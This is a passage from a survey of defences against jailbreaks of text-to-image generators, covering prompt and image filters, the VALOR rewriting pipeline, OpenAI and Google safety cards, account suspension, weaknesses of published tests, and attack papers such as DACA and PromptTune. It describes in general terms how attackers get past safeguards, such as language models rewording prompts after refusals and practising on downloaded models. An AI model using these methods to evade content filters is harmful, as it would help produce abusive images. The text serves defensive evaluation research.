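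Retraining the AEIOU filter on 25 successful attacks cut the attack's success rate by more than three quarters, which shows the possible gain from adversarial training. However, those examples had defeated that particular filter, and an optimiser, not a language model, had produced them.

LLM-written examples are easy to generate but hard to label. *JailbreakDiffBench* showed that many rewritten prompts produce harmless pictures, so labelling every rewritten prompt as harmful would teach the filter to block innocent descriptions. A better method is to generate several images from each prompt and label the prompt by the results, but this takes far more computing time.

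PromptSafe's gate gives an idea of how many false positives to expect from a small classifier of this kind, although its harmful training prompts came from existing collections, not generated attacks. It correctly identified 99.13% of harmful prompts and 93.00% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag 693 harmless ones. PromptSafe can tolerate this because a flagged prompt still produces an image. When Jing and colleagues altered the embeddings to mislead the gate, its accuracy fell to 69.63% on harmful prompts and 81.50% on harmless ones.

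A filter trained on LLM-written attacks could learn to recognise the language model's style instead of the harm. Such a filter would block many harmless prompts, because plenty of people now have a chatbot write their image prompts. The training data therefore needs to include harmless prompts from the same language model, and the test data needs to include attacks from a different one.

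## Layered moderation: the VALOR pipeline and commercial image services

Every defence described so far lets some prohibited images through, so operators usually run several in a row. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, GPT-4o-mini missed about 16% of harmful prompts as a prompt filter, and Multihead Detector missed 46.5% of harmful images. If their mistakes were independent, 0.16 × 0.465, or about 7.5%, of harmful requests would get past both. Using both also increases false alarms. The two filters wrongly blocked 13.8% of harmless prompts and 4.2% of harmless images, so together they would refuse about 17% of harmless requests.

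Independence means that a miss by one filter does not make a miss by the other more likely. Attackers can break this assumption by trying many rewordings and keeping the ones that work. Suppose half of the harmful requests to a service are untested, and the other half are prompts that attackers know will beat both filters. The prompt filter would then miss 58% of harmful requests and the image filter 73%. Multiplying these rates gives 42%, but 54% would actually get past both, because the filters would tend to miss the same requests. An attacker who uses only tested prompts would almost always succeed, failing only because of random variation between images.

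### How VALOR works

VALOR (Value-Aligned LLM-Overseen Rewriter) combines prompt checks, rewriting and an image check in one pipeline. Zhao, Chen and colleagues presented it in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* at the AAAI conference in 2026. It requires no training, and it rewrites suspicious prompts instead of refusing them.

The first stage, detection, applies three tests to the prompt. One looks for blocked words. Another computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and those of a list of unsafe phrases, and flags the prompt if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold. The third looks for combinations that are objectionable although each part may be acceptable, such as pole dancing in a parliament. With a list of sensitive places $L$, a list of inappropriate acts $A$ and a sentence encoder $f$, it flags the prompt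 $p$ if

$$\max_{\ell \in L} \cos(f(p), f(\ell)) > \tau_v \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{a \in A} \cos(f(p), f(a)) > \tau_v$$

If $\tau_v$ is 0.6, a prompt that scores 0.7 for places and 0.8 for acts is flagged. A prompt describing the same act at a party might score only 0.3 for places and would pass.

A prompt that passes all three tests goes to the generator unchanged. If a prompt fails any of them, VALOR also analyses its grammar to find words such as "not" or "banned" that apply to something unsafe. Image models handle negation badly and may draw what a sentence describes as forbidden.

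In the response stage, a language model rewrites the flagged prompt. Its instructions depend on whether the problem is explicit content, an offensive combination or a misunderstood negation. If the content is explicit, for example, the model must replace sex, gore and hate with neutral language or artistic metaphor. The new prompt has to pass another safety check before it replaces the old one.

The last stage, verification, checks the finished image. If the image is unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase to the prompt asking for a safe, respectful illustration and generates a new image. Zhao and colleagues describe no check of this second image, so an operator would have to add one and withhold the image if it also fails.

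### What VALOR gained and what it cost

The table compares VALOR on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several alternatives. RECE is a concept-erasure method. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a later version of the generator, and its developers filtered explicit images out of the training data. The two safe-image columns cover sexual prompts from I2P and prompts from the forum 4chan, and the last two columns show image quality on harmless COCO captions.

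| Defence | Safe images, I2P | Safe images, 4chan | Nudity removed, I2P | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 83.2% | – | 24.65 | 17.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 65.4% | 23.68 | 16.05 |
| ESD | 90.7% | 97.8% | 88.6% | 23.41 | 16.19 |
| RECE | 92.9% | 96.2% | 83.2% | 23.40 | 20.00 |
| SAFREE | 92.2% | 94.5% | 81.4% | 23.90 | 19.96 |
| VALOR | 92.7% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 24.65 | 15.89 |

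VALOR removed the most nudity, but its share of safe images on I2P was no better than RECE's and only slightly above that of Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose only safeguard was filtered training data. Its clearest advantage is on harmless captions, where its CLIP score equalled the unprotected model's, as expected if most captions reached the generator unchanged. In that case, VALOR's lower FID is probably a sampling effect, since it cannot improve an image without changing the caption.

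The gain also depended on the generator. With the language model DeepSeek 7B as the rewriter, the share of safe images on the I2P prompts rose from 72.2% to 98.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only from 93.7% to 100% for PixArt-α, which already made few unsafe images.

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the pipeline to see what each contributed. They used 412 prompts of their own about offensive combinations, 62.9% of which were unsafe.

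| Version | Harmless prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Full VALOR | 6.5% | 11.2% | 96.8% |
| Without the word list | 7.2% | 13.5% | 96.8% |
| Without the phrase comparison | 4.6% | 16.6% | 97.1% |
| Without the combination test | 8.5% | 12.7% | 96.1% |
| Rewriting every prompt | 100% | 0% | 97.3% |

Removing any one of the tests changed the share of safe images by less than a percentage point, so most of the improvement seems to come from rewriting and the final image check. The detectors mainly determine how many harmless prompts VALOR rewrites unnecessarily. That number is uncertain because the main results give a false positive rate of 0% on this set, not 6.5%, for the same generator and language model. The team also did not measure how often VALOR flags ordinary users' prompts.

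VALOR's detection also depended on the choice of language model. With Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, the smallest of the four that Zhao and colleagues tried, VALOR missed about a third of the ambiguous prompts in another of their test sets; with the other three, it missed at most 8%. None of the detectors, as the paper describes them, uses a language model, so the rewriter evidently does some of the detection.

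VALOR added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt. The longest delay more than doubled the generation time of Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 1.8 to 4.3 seconds. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, which takes 35.5 seconds per image, the increase was at most 6%. These are averages over only 20 prompts.

VALOR removed at least 98% of the harmful content produced by four published attacks, including SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion. All four search for or optimise words, and Zhao and colleagues did not test DACA or any other attack in which a language model rewrites the whole request. A prompt rewritten this way could contain no blocked word and resemble none of the listed phrases, in which case VALOR would pass it to the generator unchanged and only the image check would remain. Having VALOR rewrite every prompt would close this gap. In the test above, doing so lowered the CLIP score only from 26.17 to 25.84,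 but it would also alter requests that needed no change.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's image service refuses some requests outright, checks the inputs to the generator, and checks the finished picture. OpenAI's April 2026 *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives separate detection rates for the prompt and image checks. To measure these rates, the company generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, had an automated grader judge each image ten times, and counted how many of the violating images each check would have caught. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons about the request before generating the image.

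| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Expected to be missed by both, if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Violating images missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

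The two checks were close to independent on these prompts. In standard mode, both missed the same 27 images, compared with about 20 expected if they were fully independent. But OpenAI wrote the prompts in advance and did not revise them after refusals, so the result does not apply to an attacker who does.

Thinking mode shows another problem with multiplying error rates. OpenAI trained the model to turn a prohibited request into a permissible picture, which cut the share of violating images by more than two thirds. But the later checks caught a smaller share of the violations that remained. If they had still caught 96.1%, undetected violations would have made up about 0.26% of all images instead of 0.84%. The model had presumably prevented the obvious violations, so the filters had to catch the harder ones. A filter's recall therefore needs measuring again whenever an earlier layer changes.

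In the September 2026 card for Images 2.5, OpenAI lists a new check that analyses the prompt and any uploaded picture together, intended to catch malicious edits. The card also reports how often unsafe images would reach the user. For the Sunburst model, 77.0% of the adversarial prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that the user would have seen. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% on this last measure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 1.64% is about twice the rate in the Images 2.0 card, so the two cards' tests evidently differ.

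How the service avoids unsafe images varies with the subject. Sunburst produced safe pictures for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, but the service blocked nearly all the rest, and only 0.52% resulted in an unsafe image being shown. For political prompts, 90.4% resulted in safe pictures. The highest rate of unsafe images shown was 2.86%, for crime and other wrongdoing. No unsafe image got through in the extremism category, but judging by the percentages, that category appears to contain only 39 prompts, so the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

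Neither card reports how often the service refuses permitted requests. OpenAI did publish such a figure in 2025 for its GPT-4o image generator, based on conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse as well raised these figures to 97.1% and 14.4%. Many of the permitted requests were probably borderline, so ordinary users would have seen fewer refusals. On this test, though, the extra layer's wrongful refusals far outnumbered the unsafe outputs it prevented.

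A fixed set of prompts also cannot cover what outsiders invent later. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Mindgard used a seemingly harmless prompt to get sexualised and violent pictures from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

### What Google reports

Google DeepMind publishes much less about the safety of its image models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) list the same measures, including filtering the training data, further training with human feedback, attempts by specialists to break the safeguards, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". The cards don't explain whether the filters work on prompts, images or both. They contain detailed scores for image quality but no rates of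 unsafe images or wrongful refusals.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the underlying language model, reports safety and unjustified refusals only for text answers and only as changes from the previous model. The main public evidence of wrongful refusals is anecdotal, so it shows that they happen but not how often. In a thread on Google's developer forum about Gemini 3 Pro Image, popularly called Nano Banana Pro, users complain that the filters block legitimate fashion and swimwear pictures, and one reports a refusal for a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle.

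### Accounts and repeated attempts

Prompt and image filters check one request at a time. An automated attack consists of many requests, so a provider can also look for it in an account's behaviour.

OpenAI's results for Sunburst show what this could achieve. The safeguards blocked about 20 prompts for every unsafe image they let through. If the company suspended an account after $k$ blocked prompts, and attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least one unsafe image first would be

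$$1 - \left(\frac{21.9}{21.9 + 1.09}\right)^k$$

An attacker's chance of getting at least one prompt through is 14% if the account is suspended after three blocks and 38% if it is suspended after ten. Without suspension, the chance approaches 100% as the attacker keeps trying. An attacker with ten accounts, each suspended after three blocks, would have a 77% chance, so suspension works well only if new accounts are hard to get.

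Strict suspension also hurts ordinary users. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, about 8% of people who make 100 such requests would have at least three blocked. A provider could count only blocks within a short period, or have a person review the account before suspending it.

Google and OpenAI both describe measures against accounts that break their rules, but neither gives thresholds or success rates. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids attempts to circumvent safety protections. Google notifies users after a confirmed violation and can restrict them after repeated violations, and users can appeal. It may also email developers who use Gemini through its API, limit their usage, suspend their access or, as a last resort, close their accounts. OpenAI's two image cards mention monitoring and enforcement in general, but describe account suspension only for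 patterns of biological misuse.

Limits on the number of requests slow an attack down even if nobody recognises it. They matter most for attacks that learn from the service's responses, such as SneakyPrompt's word search, and less for prompts prepared on another model and submitted only once. Keverenge (2026), in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds*, reports that limits for Google's newest image model depend on the user's subscription. The same release lets Gemini generate up to ten images at once. If one prompt can supply all ten, an attacker gets ten chances to get an image past the output filter, so a limit should count images as well as prompts.

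A provider could also look for successive requests that mean nearly the same thing. This check would have to compare meanings, for example through embeddings, because a language model can change nearly all the words of a request. Similarity alone is a weak signal, because people often revise a prompt many times to get the picture they want. A series of close rewordings that begins after a refusal is more suspicious. In its card for GPT-5.6, a text model, OpenAI describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, but it does not say in its image cards whether the image service compares successive prompts in this way.

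Any check of this kind needs records, which are not kept for every customer. For language models on Vertex AI, Google Cloud logs prompts for abuse monitoring only if the customer is on its standard terms and does not pay by invoice, and those customers can ask to opt out. If the same exemptions cover image generation, the provider would have much less to examine after a series of attempts.

The academic tests don't include account suspensions or request limits. Zhao and colleagues ran VALOR on fixed collections of prompts, and Jin and colleagues counted successes per request. An attack that needs hundreds of attempts can therefore look practical in a paper even if a commercial service would suspend the account long before the attack succeeded.

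### Models that anyone can download

All of these layers depend on the provider running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and generate images on their own computer without a prompt filter, an image filter or an account. Nobody else sees the failed attempts, and only computing time limits their number.

VALOR has the same limitation, although Zhao and colleagues tested it only on open-weight generators. It can protect a website that offers Stable Diffusion, because the operator decides which programs run before and after the model, but someone who downloads Stable Diffusion can leave VALOR out. An attacker can also practise on a private copy and then submit only the most promising prompts to a hosted service, where request limits and suspensions would otherwise have interrupted the search.

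## How far the tests of these defences can be trusted

Someone with a private copy of a generator can keep rewording a prompt until it works. Few published tests of defences include such an attacker. Most tests use prompts that researchers collected or generated beforehand, and very few of those prompts were written by a language model.

The table shows how researchers tested the main defences. The first row comes from the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, and the others come from the defences' own developers.

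| Defence | What it inspects or changes | Attacks used | LLM-written prompts | Attacker knew the defence | Cost to harmless users | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with Multihead Detector | Prompt text and finished image | Five automatic attacks | Yes, from two attacks | No attack designed for it | Blocked 13.8% of prompts and 4.2% of images | A harmful image passes both filters |
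| GuardT2I | Embedding, translated into text | Four automatic attacks and I2P | No | Yes, an optimiser | Blocked 5% of prompts at the threshold used | A prompt passes and gives a prohibited image |
| SafeGuider | Embedding at the end marker | Four automatic attacks and two prompt collections | None described as such | Yes, an optimiser | Flagged 0.15% to 0.70% of captions | A prompt passes the classifier |
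| AEIOU | Attention heads in the text encoder | Five attacks | None described as such | Yes, an optimiser and a word search | Blocked 0.85% of prompts | The classifier misses a prompt |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights of the text encoder | Four automatic attacks | No | Yes, an optimiser | CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.290 | The erased subject reappears, with no filter present |
| VALOR | Prompt text and finished image | Four automatic attacks | No | No | Flagged 0% or 6.5% of harmless test prompts | The finished image is unsafe |
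| OpenAI's image service | Request, generator's inputs and finished image | Prompts written to break the rules | Not published | No | Not published | An unsafe image reaches the user |

Only the two ordinary filters were tested on prompts known to come from a language model, and nobody had designed those attacks for these filters. GuardT2I, SafeGuider, AEIOU and AdvUnlearn were tested against attackers who knew the defence, but those attackers used optimisation or search programs. None of these tests used a language model to write new prompts in response to the defence's refusals, although providers should now expect that attack.

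### Success rates that measure different things

The attack success rates reported for these three defences don't show which is the most robust, because each rate measures something different. In its developers' standard tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the highest attack success rate against SafeGuider was 5.48%. That is the share of prompts its classifier missed, whether or not they would have produced a harmful image. DACA's 8.25% against the two ordinary filters counts harmful images that passed both a prompt filter and an image filter. UnlearnDiffAtk, a program that optimised each prompt against the defended model, reached 21.13% against AdvUnlearn, which counts revivals of an erased subject with no filter present.

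An attack's success rate depends on whether success means getting a prompt past the defence or producing an image that contains nudity. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Qi and colleagues found that 60.26% of the sexual I2P prompts produced nudity without a defence, and that 5.37% got past SafeGuider. If the prompts that got past were as likely as the rest to produce nudity, roughly 3.2% of all the prompts would count as successes under the definition based on images.

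The number of images per prompt also affects the result. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues generate two images from each prompt and count a success if either is risky. If each image has an independent probability $q$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful image among $n$ is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each image independently has a 20% chance of getting past the defence ($q = 0.2$), a prompt succeeds 36% of the time with two images and 49% with three. The same defence can therefore look almost twice as weak when the tester generates two images per prompt instead of one.

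Collections of test prompts also differ in how often they work on an unprotected model, so a success rate against a defence means little without the unprotected rate. *InGuard* describes one collection, Six-CD, that keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generations are unsafe. In the tests of VALOR by Zhao and colleagues, 32.1% of the unprotected model's images for sexual I2P prompts were unsafe, compared with 7.1% after concept erasure with RECE. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the rates for violent prompts were 74.2% without protection and 20.0% with RECE. RECE's rate was nearly three times as high in the second test, but it removed a similar share of the unsafe outcomes, 73% compared with 78% in the first. The two tests covered different subjects, so this similarity may be partly chance.

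False positive rates depend just as much on the choice of harmless prompts. NSFW-Text-Classifier blocked 14.6% of real users' prompts in *JailbreakDiffBench*, but Qi and colleagues found that it blocked 29.4% of captions from one collection and 35.1% from COCO. *InGuard* points out that most public safety benchmarks release only risky prompts, so they cannot be used to measure false positives. Six-CD includes harmless prompts, but they are either risky prompts with the unwanted concept deleted or plain captions from the web. Neither kind is aimed at harmless requests that come close to the limit, which a filter is most likely to block wrongly.

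The same filter can do well in one test and badly in another, even on similar prompts. On sexual prompts from I2P, OpenAI's moderation service had an AUROC of 91.93% in the tests of GuardT2I, while Qi and colleagues report that 91.00% of such prompts got past it. Both results can be true, because Qi and colleagues evidently used a lenient threshold, at which the service blocked only about 1% of harmless captions. A fair comparison would set every filter to the same false positive rate.

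### Old prompts and adaptive attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, lists protection against an adversary who will attack the system as one reason to evaluate a defence. A fixed set of old prompts is a poor measure of that protection because the prompts were written to attack something else, usually an unprotected model or an older filter. The developer can also study the prompts and adjust the defence, but the prompts don't change in response.

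Let $s(p)$ be the probability that prompt $p$ succeeds against a defence. A fixed test estimates the average of $s$ over a collection $Q$, while an attacker looks for the highest value among all the prompts $A$ that they could write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}[s(p)] \quad \text{versus} \quad \max_{p \in A} s(p)$$

If a defence always stops 990 of 1,000 old prompts and never stops the other ten, its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those ten succeeds every time they use it.

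Defences fail more often in tests when attackers adapt to them. GuardT2I's failure rate was at most 10.20% against ready-made automatic attacks but 16% against adaptive ones, and SafeGuider's rose from 0.46% to 1.84% on one set of prompts. Jing and colleagues found that attacking either PromptSafe's protective prefix or its gate weakened its protection.

How well a defence performs in a test can depend on which attack is used. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) reports that the success rates of seven attacks against GuardT2I on violent content ranged from 0% to 46.56%. Testing only the weakest attack would make the filter look perfect.

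An adaptive test can also be too narrow. Qi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the generator's weights and every detail of SafeGuider, which is more than an outsider would know about a commercial service. But their attacker can only substitute words or inject symbols, whereas a language model can redesign the whole scene and needs only the refusals and images that any user sees. The adaptive tests of SafeGuider, GuardT2I and AEIOU all relied on the optimiser MMA-Diffusion, so their results do not cover this kind of attacker.

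### Why better tests are hard to design

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that problems of attack and defence became harder to define, solve and evaluate when research moved from simple classifiers to language models. Much of their argument also applies to image generators.

In older research on attacks against image classifiers, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. This rule let everyone compare defences, yet the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, since any text might work, and there is no formal definition of harm for judging whether an attack has succeeded. Nudity is easier to define than most prohibited subjects, which may be why so many papers on image generators test it.

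The worst attack is also harder to find in text than in images, because a program can adjust a pixel slightly and measure whether the attack improves, but text changes in whole words. Rando and colleagues wrote that people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. Language models have improved since, so this may be changing, but a developer still cannot treat the strongest attack a program finds as the worst case.

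One response is to study a smaller problem rigorously. Rando and colleagues give the example of attacks limited to a fixed-length prefix, and AdvUnlearn's training attack, a short adjustable prefix, is close to this. Researchers can compare defences properly within such a limit, but the results don't extend to an attacker who rewrites the entire prompt.

Researchers often use an AI model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence with an output filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score, because both miss the same harmful material. *JailbreakDiffBench* may have a mild form of this problem, because GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts and the closely related GPT-4o judged the images. Closed systems also change without notice, which may be one reason OpenAI's image moderation did much better in a 2026 test than in Jin and colleagues' benchmark.

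Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average than their predecessors, but see little improvement in the worst case. How much the worst case matters depends on the harm. Cutting the share of unsafe pictures from 5% to 1% helps ordinary users even if a determined attacker still gets through, but a single convincing fake photograph of a politician can do damage.

### What independent comparisons found

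*T2I-RiskyPrompt* contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. A vision-language model judges each image against a written description of the risky elements the prompt should produce, which is based on human annotations. This judge was 91.8% accurate with only 3 billion parameters. It checks whether the image matches the request, so it could overlook harm of a different kind.

The benchmark team tested nine internal defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Copyright infringement proved especially difficult:

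| Defence | Prompts that gave a risky image | CLIP score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 30.97 |
| UCE | 54.5% | 27.36 |
| SPEED | 85.4% | 30.52 |
| MACE | 28.1% | 23.91 |
| TRCE | 15.7% | 30.40 |

Training collapsed for RECE and SafetyDPO, leaving unusable models. The remaining three methods, which steer generation without changing the weights, did not protect adequately either. SPEED did much better on political content, cutting the rate from 91.4% to 20.1%, so a good result in one category does not predict a good result in another.

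Several methods that work on a single concept did poorly in these tests when they had to suppress several at once, so papers that erase one subject at a time can give a misleading impression. The methods that fine-tune the model did better. AdvUnlearn was not among the nine methods tested. Zhang and colleagues, a different team, developed it and erased nudity, styles and objects in separate experiments, so its robustness may not carry over to a model that has to suppress many subjects together.

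MACE's low CLIP score confirms the trade-off between robustness and image quality seen in AdvUnlearn's tests. TRCE seems to avoid most of this trade-off, but it shares several authors with the benchmark. MJA, the LLM-based attack that performed best in the benchmark, also shares several authors with it. The benchmark's comparison of the other methods is more independent.

The team also tested filters on the same generator:

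| Filter | Prompts that gave a risky image |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Word list written for the benchmark | 11.9% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 24.7% |
| CLIP-based NSFW image classifier | 66.2% |
| Q16 image classifier | 51.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% |

The paper gives 17.0% as the average for NSFW-Text-Classifier, but that is its rate for political metaphors. The average across the 14 categories is 24.7%. Using the corrected average, the classifier prevented about 69% of the successes, close to the 71.6% recall that Kim and colleagues measured on prompts from the same benchmark. Q16 prevented 35%, roughly in line with its 41% recall in *JailbreakDiffBench*. Different teams therefore get similar results for these ordinary classifiers.

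With the filters combined, 8.9% of the prompts still produced a risky image. If the filters' misses had been independent within each category, the figure would have been only about 2.3%, so these four public filters evidently miss many of the same prompts. By contrast, OpenAI's prompt and image checks came close to independence in the company's own test. For weapons and conflict, the combination let through 18.1% and the text classifier alone 11%, which should be impossible if any one filter can block a request.

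The two benchmarks' results differ most for LLM-written prompts. Jin and colleagues measured attack success rates below 9%, whereas *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports high rates against NSFW-Text-Classifier. The test conditions probably explain much of the difference. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* used one filter at a time for its main attack results, allowed two images per prompt, and started from requests already known to produce risky pictures.

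It also gives reason to doubt that results from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used in most tests, apply to newer models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky images for 79.0% of the prompts, compared with 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 90.3% for HiDream. The team had discarded prompts that failed on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which inflates the rates for those two models, but HiDream was not used in that selection. Newer models follow complicated descriptions better, so a defence that relies on an indirect prompt failing to produce the intended picture may weaken when a provider upgrades its generator.

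*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) found that the most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the generators tested. This rate is not directly comparable with the much lower ones in *JailbreakDiffBench*, because *RT2I-Bench* also counts attacks that make an image depart from its prompt without making it harmful. Of the 1,612 strong adversarial prompts in the benchmark, 1,439 lead to misaligned or targeted images and only 173 to toxic ones. The 60% figure therefore supports the general claim that generators are easy to mislead, but it is not the success rate of jailbreaks. The prompts work on many systems, so they are useful for a quick check of a new model. Once developers train on them, the prompts will have the same weakness as any other fixed set.

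The only outside checks on individual defences come from rival teams, who have a reason to make their own methods look better. The results conflict most for SafeGuider. Its developers found that at most 6.44% of prompts got past it in standard tests and at most 7.34% in an adaptive attack, but Huang and colleagues found that fluent "visual synonyms" produced nudity in 37% of cases. SafeGuider shortens suspicious prompts instead of refusing them, so it may have flagged and edited some of these prompts without preventing the nude images. AdvUnlearn's own figure of 21.13% held up better. Later teams measured 17% and 30.5% for nudity on two sets of fluent prompts.

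### A minimum test for fluent prompts

None of the tests in the first table meets all the conditions now needed to test a defence against LLM-written prompts. The prompts should be new and come from a language model that played no part in building the defence. After each attempt, that model should receive what an ordinary user would see, either a refusal or an image, and be able to revise its prompt. If the developers then retrain the defence on the successful attacks, they need new requests, and preferably a different language model, for the final test.

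Tests should allow the same number of attempts per request against every defence, such as 20, and report how the attack's success rate rises with the number of attempts. They should allow as many against the unprotected generator, to measure how many requests the language model could fulfil without any defence. The computing time is manageable, since 400 requests with 20 attempts each require at most 8,000 images per defence, or about 40 hours on one graphics card at 18 seconds per image.

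The developers should fix the threshold before the attack begins and state the false positive rate at that threshold. The harmless prompts should include real users' requests, requests close to the limit, and harmless prose from the attacking language model, so that a filter cannot do well just by recognising the model's style. The sample must also be large enough, because even with no false alarms in 300 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. If a defence edits prompts or changes the model, the developers should also count the harmless pictures it noticeably alters.

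Finally, people should check the images, including a random sample of those that the automatic judge considered harmless. Suppose there is one attempt per request. If people confirm $h$ harmful images, the judge clears $m$ others, and people find a share $r$ of a sample from those $m$ to be harmful, the corrected success rate over $N$ requests is

$$\frac{h + r\,m}{N}$$

In DACA's attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 228 images passed the filters. The judge labelled 33 of them harmful, and people confirmed 32, so an estimated 8.0% of the 400 requests produced harmful images. People did not check the 195 images the judge cleared. If they had checked 50 of those and found two harmful ones, the estimate would have risen to about 10%.

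A defence that passes one of these tests has withstood attacks from one language model over a limited number of attempts. A real attacker may have a stronger model and try more times, so a pass is less conclusive than a failure.

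## What attack papers give a defender

Testing a defence against LLM-written prompts requires a set of such prompts, and most public ones come from attack papers. How much an attack paper helps a defender depends on what it reports besides its success rate, and four examples show the range. Language models wrote the prompts in three of these papers, and people wrote them in the fourth.

*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) introduced DACA, an attack that got 74.8% of its prompts past the safeguards of DALL·E 3 and 64.0% past those of Midjourney. DACA was later one of the two LLM-based attacks in *JailbreakDiffBench*. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, the PromptTune attack got 66% to 100% of its prompts past three ordinary filters. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image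 Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83.5% to 99.0% of the prompts from its attack, OptJail, passed three text filters built on language models. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that hand-written prompts in everyday language produced restricted images from Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen in 49% to 74% of attempts.

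The table records what each paper offers beyond these rates.

| Paper | Proposes a countermeasure | Tests one | Identifies the safeguard that failed | Notifies companies | Releases data or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and Chen | Yes | One, informally | No, gives rates for whole services | Yes, without naming them | Yes, openly |
| PromptTune paper | One idea | No | Yes, tests five separately | Planned | Code openly; plans to restrict the training data and the tuned model |
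| Chen and colleagues | Several ideas | No | Yes for public filters, no for DALL·E 3 | Planned, 90 days before release | Planned, only for researchers who sign an agreement |
| Mustafa and colleagues | General suggestions | No | No | Not mentioned | No full prompt list or tools |

### Beyond a call for better defences

All four papers go at least a little further than asking for stronger safeguards. The PromptTune paper suggests using the attacking language model while training the image model, so that even adversarial prompts no longer produce harmful pictures. This would be adversarial training against fluent prompts instead of the short prefixes AdvUnlearn uses, and it might fix the weakness AdvUnlearn showed on fluent prompts. Without an experiment, nobody knows how much it would reduce image quality.

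Chen and colleagues discuss defences in the most detail. An earlier version of their paper, which called the attack GhostPrompt, left defences to future work, but the 2026 version has a section on them. It mainly proposes having a language model rewrite every prompt into a neutral version before the generator receives it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this would also change legitimate romance scenes, anatomy illustrations and figure studies, and that a rewriter lenient enough to leave these alone would let sophisticated attacks through. When Zhao and colleagues had VALOR rewrite every prompt, the average CLIP score hardly fell, but that could happen even if rewriting greatly changed the few kinds of prompt that worry Chen and colleagues.

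They also sketch two ways to make image filters less sensitive to irrelevant details in a picture, and estimate that one could lower the share of images that pass the filter by up to 16.5 percentage points. That figure is the full contribution of one component of the attack, so only a perfect countermeasure to that component would achieve it, and they have not built one.

Mustafa and colleagues make broader suggestions. They recommend checking that the finished image matches the prompt, training filters on simple hand-written attacks, and using models that judge text and image together. A developer could start from any of these, but the paper gives no error rates or costs to help choose between them.

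Deng and Chen first proposed checking the finished image. When they asked GPT-4 to review images from their attack, it labelled 47.4% of them inappropriate, and they suspected that DALL·E 3 had let the pictures through because of the cost of image checks. A revised version of the paper reports an informal test of one countermeasure, in which more than 95% of the adversarial prompts still got through. Negative results like this can save a provider from building a defence that does not work.

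The clearest exception is *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024), which tests a defence against its own attack, which is spread over several requests. The paper attributes the failure to safeguards that gave too little weight to earlier turns of the conversation and to the picture that would result. The defence is an added instruction. Telling the model to describe the planned image before drawing it stopped 26% of the attacks on average across four chatbots, telling it to judge whether the image was safe stopped 94%, and both together stopped 97%.

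These percentages come from 40 cases chosen because they had already beaten all four chatbots. Some might have failed on a second try even without the defence, so the true improvement may be smaller. The attack also stayed the same after the defence was in place. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it did not test how often the defence refuses permitted pictures. A model that judges every picture in advance may refuse many of them, as happened in OpenAI's tests when its chat model could refuse image requests. The paper does acknowledge that describing each image first is inefficient.

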